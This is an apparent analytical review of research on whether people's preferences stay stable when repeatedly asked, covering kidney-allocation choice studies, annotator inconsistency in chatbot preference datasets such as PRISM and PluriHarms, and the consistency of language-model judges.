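Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue for a middle position, that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. They tested this with unpleasant noises, which nobody had experience of choosing. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. They divided 84 students into four groups. One read descriptions of noises and another also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one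 option was the same noise for fewer points, and a fourth made hard choices that required trade-offs. Everyone then chose one noise from each of the 45 possible pairs of ten new noises, and finally rated all ten.

Hoeffler and Ariely counted the choices that contradicted a person's final ratings. In the group that had only heard noises, these fell from 35% of choices at the start of the 45 choices to 21% at the end. The share also fell significantly in the groups that had read descriptions or made easy choices, but not in the group that had made hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest. However, the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups they compared, so the experiment is stronger evidence that practice in general stabilises preferences than that hard choices do so fastest.

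The students who had made easy choices were also more confident in their later preferences than those who had made hard ones, but they were no more consistent. Confidence predicted consistency better elsewhere. In Switzerland, people were more likely to repeat a choice they had felt certain about, and in New Zealand, the amounts people said they would pay were more stable among respondents who felt certain.

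The New Zealand study had two retests, so it could test discovery directly. If people were learning what they wanted, their second and third answers should have matched better than their first and second. The two rates were almost the same, at 28% and 29%. This may not count against Plott's hypothesis, which requires feedback, because nobody had to live beside the sea wall they had chosen. The arthritis patients' agreement did rise, from 76% in the second interview to 87% in the third, but some patients had dropped out by then, and those who remained may have been the more consistent ones.

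Even if repetition makes people's answers consistent, the answers they settle on may be arbitrary. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, describe an example in which thinking about the digits of their social security number affected how much people would pay for a bottle of wine. Such influences can persist through later decisions. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the choices are consistent with one another but follow from an arbitrary starting point. People can also become consistent by adopting a simpler rule for deciding, whether or not it reflects what they care about.

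The Swiss survey contains a similar case. After the choices, Brouwer and colleagues asked people the most they would pay for the nationwide clean-up. The average was 103 francs in the first survey and 95 francs two years later, which was not a significant difference. But in the last survey, half of the respondents answered this question before making the choices, and their average was 157 francs. Among people who made the choices first, answers were also related to the price of the last option they had picked. Repeating the survey in its original order would have produced a stable value without revealing that it depended on the order of the questions.

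Studies disagree about how long constructed preferences last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, by Simon and colleagues (2008), was designed to test this. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites that work as evidence that constructed preferences fade within minutes, but also cites a study in which they lasted for years. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. If so, high test-retest agreement cannot show whether people discovered their preferences or constructed them. A better test would randomly assign people to groups with different starting prices or question orders, let them practise, and then check whether the groups' answers converge. Convergence would favor discovery, while lasting differences between the groups would show coherent arbitrariness.

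### Unfamiliarity or complexity?

Comparing the apple and wind farm studies suggests that people are more consistent about familiar goods, but the two studies differ in almost every other way. The apple buyers were retested after two weeks and had real money at stake. The health studies offered only two options per question, which makes it more likely that repeated answers match by chance. In those studies, students choosing between treatments for knee injuries repeated 86% of their choices, while arthritis patients choosing between arthritis medicines repeated 76% at their first retest. This casts some doubt on whether familiarity is decisive, but the patients were retested after a longer interval, so it doesn't show that familiarity has no effect.

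Rigby and colleagues came closest to separating novelty from the format of the survey. They used four versions of a choice experiment about food. Three described a new stem-cell technology in different words, and the fourth described a technology that was not new. After six months they found high stability in both preferences and choices; Mørkbak and Olsen give a figure of 64% identical choices from an earlier paper by Rigby and Burton. The respondent's cognitive ability, which the researchers measured within the survey, and the complexity of the choice significantly predicted consistency, but the novelty of the technology did not. This is some evidence against a large effect of novelty, though respondents were still choosing food, which people buy all the time, and results might differ for a wholly new kind of good.

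Rigby and colleagues measured complexity by entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely to be chosen. A complex choice in this sense is largely a close call, and it need not involve much information or any unfamiliar ideas. Mørkbak and Olsen likewise found that people repeated a choice of apples more often when the estimated difference in value between the options was larger, so close calls lower agreement even for a familiar good.

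Brouwer and colleagues measured the difference between options by adding up the differences in their attributes. Larger differences strongly predicted a repeated choice after six months but had no detectable effect after two years. The researchers think people had probably learned and refined their preferences, which made hard choices between similar options easier. If that were the whole explanation, overall consistency should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 63% to 59%. Perhaps people's preferences had drifted enough in two years to change some of the easy choices too. The measure was also crude because it ignored how much people cared about each attribute.

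Direct measures of experience have only weakly predicted how consistently people answer. Matthews and colleagues recorded how often people visited the peninsula, how far they travelled and whether their family owned a holiday house there. Only family ownership of a holiday house was associated with more consistent answers, and only in the first retest. But everyone in the study had visited within the past year, so it could not compare people who knew the beaches with people who had never seen them. Visitors who knew a beach also did not necessarily know how to trade it against taxes, which few of them can have done before.

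## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Hardly anyone has had to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, so researchers can make these choices easier or harder while keeping them about equally unfamiliar. This makes kidney allocation surveys a useful follow-up to the choice experiments, in which complexity predicted consistency better than novelty did.

Patients far outnumber donated kidneys, and transplant programmes already use algorithms to match donors with patients. Some researchers want these algorithms to reflect people's views about who should get a kidney first, and they usually survey each person once to learn those views.

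### Six pairs in every session

To test whether asking once is enough, Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose between hypothetical patients in up to ten online sessions over two weeks. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey and also uses its data. Each session had about 60 choices. In the simpler version, the patients differed in how much they drank, how many children depended on them, their life expectancy and their criminal record. Participants learned that the patient they picked would probably have a successful operation, and that the other would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year. They had to pick one, but could change their minds in a pop-up window before confirming.

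Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the presentation shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second, which used more complicated patients. On uncontroversial pairs, where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, response stability was about 99%. On the second study's controversial pairs it was 86% to 88%, so people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. This is within the 8% to 20% range the paper cites for sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several.

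The 99% figure limits how much of this inconsistency can come from accidental clicks. People should click on the wrong patient by accident about as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, so these slips probably explain only about one answer in a hundred. Few participants can have been guessing throughout, because guessing would have shown up on the easy pairs too. Misreading is harder to rule out, since a pair with many conflicting details gives people more to misread.

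### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the patients now had eight characteristics. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the characteristics in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides. One of the six was:

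| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependants | 0 | 3 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 20 | 20 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Obese | Normal |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 5% | 5% |

This pair is easy for someone who thinks parents should always come first, or for someone who would never favour a violent criminal, but hard for someone who believes both things matter.

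In two easier pairs, most of the characteristics favoured the same patient. In the two most complicated pairs, the patients differed on all eight characteristics, and each had strong points. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the two easier pairs. These figures slightly understate the inconsistency, because each person answered a given pair only six to ten times, and having few repetitions makes answers look more stable than they are.

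Because each pair appeared twice per session, one could also use the data to measure how much of the inconsistency arises within about twenty minutes and how much between days. The published figures combine the two.

### Close calls explain most of the changes

Boerstler and colleagues tested several explanations for why people changed their answers. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they repeated it. This suggests that they were struggling with the decision rather than clicking carelessly, which should be fast. The number of characteristics on which the patients differed explained little. The best explanation was that the person valued the two patients almost equally.

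Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for one person answering many times, 99% stability on easy pairs would correspond to a gap of 4.6 between the patients' scores, and 87% stability on hard pairs to a gap of 1.9. Two patients who differ in eight ways can still have very different scores if most of the differences favor the same patient or the person cares about only one of the differences.

Keswani and colleagues measured how close the two patients in a pair were for each participant. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic from their answers to the pairs that did not repeat, then used those weights to score each patient in the repeated pairs. In their regression, response stability was 4.3 percentage points higher for each extra unit of difference between the two scores. A pair whose scores differed by 3 would therefore be about 13 points more stable than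 a pair with equal scores.

People who relied on more characteristics were also less consistent. The regression predicts stability 24 points lower for someone who weighs all eight equally than for someone who uses only one. Slower participants were somewhat less consistent.

Part of the relationship with closeness may come from how the researchers measured it. Someone who answers erratically will have small estimated weights, for the same reason that noisy answers lower the scale parameter in a choice experiment, so every pair will look like a close call for that person. The regression allows for differences in how stable people's answers are overall, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

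The same pattern appeared among the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. This makes the test cleaner, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate must also decide the hard cases.

### Indifference and inner conflict

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where a person has no real reason to favour either option, from conflict, where the person has strong reasons on both sides. In its example, people are indifferent about whether a runaway trolley spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but conflicted about whether it spares their mother or a thousand strangers. The Bradley-Terry model represents both as a score gap near zero. Flanigan and Si argue that a forced choice at best hides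 the conflict and at worst prompts an arbitrary answer. In their simulations, letting people report indecision often reduced the number of questions needed.

Most close choices between kidney patients are probably conflicts, since participants believed that the patient they didn't choose would die. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney choices, 6 of 20 participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients.

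Flanigan and Si also describe how answers can seem inconsistent when they aren't, because some principles concern a whole set of decisions and can't be applied to one pair at a time. For example, someone might think that people with criminal records should usually wait longer, but object to a system in which these patients never receive a kidney. After passing over several such patients, this person might choose the next one, even if they rejected the same patient two days earlier. To detect this, a study would have to check whether people's answers depend on the choices they have just made.

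### Does the decision rule change?

Someone can change their answers to close calls without changing their priorities. To look for changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues estimated a separate decision rule for each person in each session. The rule gives a weight to each of the eight characteristics and predicts which patient the person would choose. They then applied the rules from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how often the predictions matched. They corrected this rate for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does, and called the result model stability. It is 1 if the two rules always make the same prediction and 0 if they match no more often than chance.

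Response stability therefore describes a person's answers to the same pair, while model stability describes the rule that seems to explain all their answers. Model stability is harder to measure, because 60 answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely. Suppose a participant's priorities never change, and the rule estimated from each session predicts the right choice for 92% of pairs. If the two rules' mistakes are unrelated, they will make the same prediction for 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of pairs. After correcting for 50% chance agreement, model stability would be only about 0.71.

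Boerstler and colleagues dealt with this problem by simulating participants who applied a fixed rule with perfect consistency. The rules they estimated for these simulated participants still seemed to change from session to session, entirely because of estimation error. Only changes larger than this baseline are evidence that a real participant's priorities changed. The baseline is probably too low, because real people also answer inconsistently, which makes their rules harder to estimate. Simulating people with fixed priorities and a realistic amount of inconsistency in their answers would give a better baseline.

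Keswani and colleagues found that model stability was lower when more time separated the two sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. Estimation error should not depend on how many days have passed, so some people's priorities probably did drift. But the correlation is weak, and practice could also have contributed to it, since people had more practice by the later sessions. The 132 people who completed all five sessions, about a third of the sample, also account for about half of the pairs of sessions that the researchers could compare.

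### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups, and proposed a mechanism for each.

| Responses | Decision rule | People | What seemed to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a fairly simple rule and relied more and more on their most important characteristic |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, but from a more complicated starting point |
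| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many characteristics in much the same way, which produced inconsistent answers |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many characteristics and kept changing how much each one counted |

The third group resembles the people in Achen's account of opinion surveys, who have steady views but report them with error. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in the fourth group may have treated each pair as a separate problem or answered more randomly. These participants also answered faster than the third group, so carelessness is a more plausible explanation for them than for the others.

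It is hard to tell whether the fourth group's priorities really changed. Noisy answers make a person's estimated rule unstable even if their priorities are fixed, which may be why the two kinds of stability were strongly correlated, at 0.65. Keswani and colleagues cite as evidence of change that the total movement in this group's estimated weights rose steadily across sessions (a correlation of 0.74). But they calculated the total by adding up the movement between each session and the next, so it could never fall, and it would rise even for someone whose estimated weights merely fluctuated around the same values.

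Dropout could also have affected the grouping. The formula for overall model stability adds up a person's figures for each pair of consecutive sessions, so there are four figures to add for someone who completed five sessions but only two for someone who completed three. If the researchers applied the formula as published, people who left early would tend to be placed in the unstable half, however steady their rules were.

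### How much of the prediction error is noise?

Keswani and colleagues also tested how well AI models could predict the participants' choices. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. They also trained a single model, based on the older language model GPT-2, on half of everyone's answers. It made more errors than the individual models in every group, but the gap between the least and most stable groups was only 5 percentage points.

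Some of this gap would appear even if the models had learned everyone's priorities equally well. When people depart from their usual answer in the test data, a model that correctly predicts the usual answer is marked wrong. Let e be the share of pairs on which a model mispredicts a person's usual choice, and f the share on which the person departs from it. If these are independent, then:

recorded error = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × f

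Suppose that stable people depart from their usual choice 5% of the time and unstable people 20% of the time:

| Model mispredicts the usual choice | Recorded error for stable people | Recorded error for unstable people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 14% | 26% | 12 points |
| 30% of the time | 32% | 38% | 6 points |

The gap is smaller for the worse model because unusual answers turn some of its wrong predictions into right ones. With these invented but plausible rates, noisy test answers alone nearly reproduce both reported gaps. The rest could come from noise in the training answers, which makes a person's priorities harder to learn, or from the more complicated rules that unstable people seem to use.

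Noise may actually contribute less. Keswani and colleagues chose the repeated pairs partly because people disagreed about them to different degrees, and answers to ordinary pairs may be more consistent. Testing the models against each person's most frequent answer to the repeated pairs would remove much of the noise and show how much of the gap remains.

Increases in error over time are better evidence that priorities changed, because constant noise would not make predictions worse in later sessions. In the least stable group, the individual models did get worse over time, and the decline was statistically significant for those trained on the first, third or fourth session. The effect was small. For models trained on the first session, each doubling of the number of questions since training added about 0.8 percentage points to the error rate in that group and 0.4 in the most stable group.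 People may also have answered more carelessly in later sessions, which would increase the error rate too.

Measuring how consistently a person answers does little to improve predictions of their choices. Sheraz and colleagues trained models on everyone's answers together, then added a measure of each person's consistency. Across three methods and two datasets, this changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 87% to 92%. They see potential in the idea, but the result is unsurprising because we can't tell which patient someone will choose next just from knowing that they are inconsistent.

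### Dropout, lay participants and hypothetical patients

Of the 1,227 people in the larger study who passed the attention checks, a third completed three sessions, and 11% completed all five. If the people who stayed were more consistent than those who dropped out, as in the food survey by Rigby and colleagues, the general public would change its answers more often than the 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues found.

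These results don't show how consistent transplant doctors would be. Experience may have given them settled rules for common cases, though their hardest cases could still be close calls. They also have to consider clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points out that such simplified pairs leave these out, and that the participants have mostly come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. People elsewhere may have different priorities, or different ideas about when it is acceptable to be undecided.

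These choices were hypothetical, and people might think harder if lives depended on them. But more thought would not necessarily make them more consistent. In both studies, slower answers were associated with less consistency, probably because hard choices take longer. Someone who sees strong reasons on both sides may still be undecided after an hour of thought. Real stakes would probably reduce careless answers more than they would make people consistent on close choices.

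### Which preference should an AI follow?

Suppose a participant chooses patient B, who has three children and a criminal record, throughout the first week, then patient A throughout the second. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination of the two, or the one the person would consider right. They call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection or greater exposure to the problem. They argue that AI systems should take account of legitimate changes but ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness or a lapse in attention.

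*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied closely to people's past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as circumstances change, which favors the later preference. But the system itself may have caused the change in preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences, which would partly protect the earlier preference.

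A third option is to follow what people would prefer if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution. It works best if people have underlying preferences that they gradually discover, much as Plott supposed. But people sometimes adapt to the options they have, or deliberately take up a new way of life, in which case there may be no single underlying preference to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that it is still an open question which preference changes are legitimate.

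Even with an agreed definition of legitimacy, a record of choices would not be enough to apply it. Many participants with stable responses used simpler rules as the sessions went on. By the last session, one of them might be deciding almost entirely by the number of children. This person could make the same choices whether they had concluded that children matter most or were tired of comparing eight characteristics. An AI should follow the later rule if they had changed their mind, but the earlier rule is the better guide if they were tired.

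More repetition would not solve this problem. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated answers can separate persistent disagreement from random variation, but a shortcut that someone adopts out of boredom can be as persistent as a considered judgement. A developer also has to know why answers changed before choosing a technical remedy. Keswani and colleagues mention methods that give more weight to recent choices, which suit a real change of mind, and methods that are robust to noisy answers, which suit random error.

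The sessions took about 22 minutes each and were nearly two days apart on average, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off before the next one began. This makes tiredness a somewhat less likely reason for the simpler rules, though people could still have been bored with the task.

Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This should help, but people don't always describe their own decisions accurately. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each characteristic had influenced them. The two groups with stable responses tended to rate more characteristics as important than their choices suggested, although the differences between groups were only borderline significant. Showing people their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by would be more direct. Some might choose the later answer and explain what changed their mind, while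 others might say they still can't decide.

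## Chatbot answers rated more than once by the same person

The kidney researchers repeated questions on purpose. Datasets of chatbot preferences seldom include deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for cases where the same person happened to rate the same item, or nearly the same item, more than once. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

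*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant could not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. The researchers chose a slider because it captures how strongly people prefer an answer, though they acknowledge that it adds noise to each person's scores.

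The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts.

### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items by using a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

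Both figures include rating differences that a careful annotator might have intended. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt and virtually identical answers. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different answers, one of which may have been better.

An appendix also gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, with no explanation for the difference. Judging by its size, this larger pool may consist mostly of rival answers to the same prompt, which people were supposed to score differently. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs, so 8,011 opening prompts would produce at most about 48,000 pairs, and somewhat fewer because some models failed to answer. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs fits this pool much better than the 683 pairs.

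In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one of two prompts about abusing a cat asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

The other three pairs are a better test of framing consistency, which is whether people give the same answer to different wordings with the same meaning.

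| Request, worded in two ways | Average scores | Differed by 15 points or less | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where senior Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 89% | 5% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48 and 49 | 63% | 22% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 80 and 65 | 58% | 24% |

One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as identical and attribute the difference to the wording. But annotators as a group scored the second version 15 points lower, perhaps because maximising power sounds more like an engineer's goal than sabotage. If so, readers took the two versions to mean slightly different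 things.

The group average is reasonable evidence that wording matters. The individual swings are harder to interpret because PluriHarms never repeated a prompt word for word, and some annotators might have moved 30 points on an exact repeat. Measuring the effect of wording requires both exact and reworded repeats, so that ordinary inconsistency can be subtracted. The researchers' follow-up survey was too small to settle the matter, with 15 people and two pairs of prompts, only one of which showed a significant shift.

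### Four categories of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories and propose a way to recognise each.

| Category | What the answer reflects | Proposed test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Repeat the identical item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whichever considerations came to mind | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
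| Measurement artifact | A fault in the process, such as confusion about the scale | Change the order of the options, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person's values or tastes, even if not fully settled | Check that it survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's related answers and behaviour | Train on it |

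They note that none of the consistency tests can detect differences in how people interpret "helpful" if each person sticks to one interpretation. Finding those differences requires interviews or comparisons between groups.

The tests also don't reliably distinguish the categories. A person facing a close call may fail the repetition test, as many of the kidney participants did, despite caring a great deal about the outcome. Someone with a non-attitude can pass it by always choosing the first option. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also ask whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

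They applied this approach to 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These figures are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of the whole dataset. The 25 non-attitudes would be 5% of the exact repeats if PRISM contained 500 of them, but 25% if it contained 100. The paper does not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so readers can't calculate a rate even for repeated items. It also doesn't show how many of the consistent answers were non-attitudes.

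In the most striking example of a non-attitude, one annotator typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that no plausible preference could produce these scores. That may be right, but PRISM's annotators scored answers side by side, so a score may partly depend on the other answers shown. A plain greeting might get 100 next to a refusal and 10 next to three warmer replies.

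Some of the 44 cases may be identical answers rated side by side rather than one answer rated at different times. At each later turn of a PRISM conversation, one model gave two answers, which could be identical. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing the user's money. Two separate conversations are unlikely to have produced such a specific reply, so the annotator may have seen both copies on the screen and marked one down as a duplicate. The time between ratings would show whether this happened.

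Cases classified as constructed preferences usually involve an answer with both a good and a bad side. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Cases classified as measurement artifacts include a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 factual cases. None of the remaining 18 were. The researchers take this as support for their categories, but it largely follows from their method, which treats the lack of any plausible preference about the content as a sign of a non-attitude. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, even though the paper's main concern is that people lack real preferences on value questions. On this evidence,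 the clearest non-attitudes are about pleasantries and plain facts, and a developer loses little by ignoring them.

### Do inconsistent annotators see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. In PluriHarms, annotators who were more inconsistent tended to rate content as less harmful (the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). They also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

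"Inconsistency" here does not refer to repeated or reworded items. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / variance in random groups of the same size

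A ratio well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But PluriHarms deliberately includes milder and more serious prompts on similar themes, so a person who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio.

The scale or the ratio itself might produce the correlation. Scores near 0 or 100 have less room to vary, so if most ratings are above the middle, stricter annotators will show less variation. Dividing by each person's own variance removes much of this effect, but not all. For example, the table shows the ratios of two hypothetical annotators for a theme with mostly serious prompts. Both score every prompt either 0 or 100, apply a fixed standard, and would give exactly the same answers again, but one is stricter.

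| | Share of theme rated harmful | Share of all prompts rated harmful | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 90% | 50% | (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36 |
| Lenient annotator | 50% | 20% | (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.56 |

The lenient annotator appears four times as inconsistent, though neither annotator ever changes an answer. The scale and the ratio together can therefore produce a negative correlation even when every answer is reliable, but they may not account for the whole −0.65. In a theme with mostly mild prompts, the effect would reverse, because the lenient annotator would rate nearly everything 0 and look very consistent. Calculating the correlation separately for serious and mild themes would be a useful check.

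The ratio may reflect the mix of prompts in a theme more than a person's reliability. In the researchers' model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators, and age, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio.

The effects of filtering also appear smaller in the appendix. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13-point shift in average ratings that the paper attributes to filtering is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise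 the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Removing annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, especially in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. A fair test would compare the 17 flips with the number caused by random removal. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Three objections

Some of the inconsistencies may come from annotators not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against this because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the item. But someone can pass a check and lose focus ten minutes later, and attention may itself depend on content, since people probably read a greeting less carefully than an answer about politics. For many of the 25 non-attitudes, the ratings would look the same whether the person had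 no preference or didn't bother to express one.

Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency. For example, a developer could extend the Bradley-Terry model so that some annotators and some items are noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They reply that different problems need different treatments, because an answer that depends on the wording contains some information about the person's values and a random answer contains none. This is convincing and is the best argument for collecting repeated answers, since a model can't tell these cases apart if each person answers only once. They also reply that ordinary noise models can't easily handle errors that all lean towards leniency, but this argument relies on the doubtful correlation of −0.65.

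They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank the others, because a person whose true test-retest agreement is 80% would usually score between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats.

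### Retests with the same users

A planned retest removes the need to search for accidental repeats. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, mentioned earlier, covered only 75 comparisons by ten people. In each comparison, a person chose between two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the answers was written with access to personal information about them. The researchers hid people's earlier choices during the retest.

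| First answer | Same side three days later | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 41% to 74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 60% to 84% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 57% to 77% |

The intervals overlap widely, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength of preference made no difference. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat the comparisons as independent even though each person contributed seven or eight. The result is worth taking seriously mainly because it agrees with the larger studies of apples and kidneys.

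Switching from "slightly better" to "about the same" seems to count as a change of side, though it is hardly a change of mind, so the 59% may understate how steady the weaker preferences were. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the changes, since these were people's own questions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also compares the retest with how well its reward model predicts people's choices. The model was right on 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% retest figure. However, a model's accuracy can exceed test-retest agreement. Someone who picks their usual answer 85% of the time repeats an answer only about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85% of the time. Ignoring ties, the upper limit on accuracy here could be anywhere from 74%, if the inconsistency is concentrated in some comparisons, to 85%,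 if it is spread evenly.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them the statements they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Of these people, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. This is a weak test, since people could agree without recalling or rewriting anything, and 47% made edits when given the chance.

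Participants' judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. After talking to four models at once, they both rated and ranked them. The two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants had no time to forget the conversations or develop new values, so some of the inconsistency must come from the way they were asked, along with ordinary noise. Someone can have a lasting view of what a good assistant is like and still be unsure which of two decent ones is better.

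### Are model judges steadier?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers. A model doesn't get tired or remember its last verdict, but its output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each with identical instructions. In one task, the models compared two chatbots' conversations and chose a winner or a tie. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. On a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with an article, the figures were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 respectively.

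Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. This is a stricter standard than agreement between two runs. Two runs would agree 74% of the time on average if the remaining conversations all split two to one, and 61% if they all got three different verdicts. The 68% from the memory study falls within this range, so Qwen 3 was about as consistent as the ten people in that study, though the tasks were different and newer models may do better.

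Developers can make a model repeat its answers by turning off the randomness, so that it always picks the most likely next word. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on the summaries, the verdicts did not become more accurate. Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.2% of the time without randomness and 79.4% on an average run with it. The majority verdict from three random runs was slightly more accurate, at 80.6%, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

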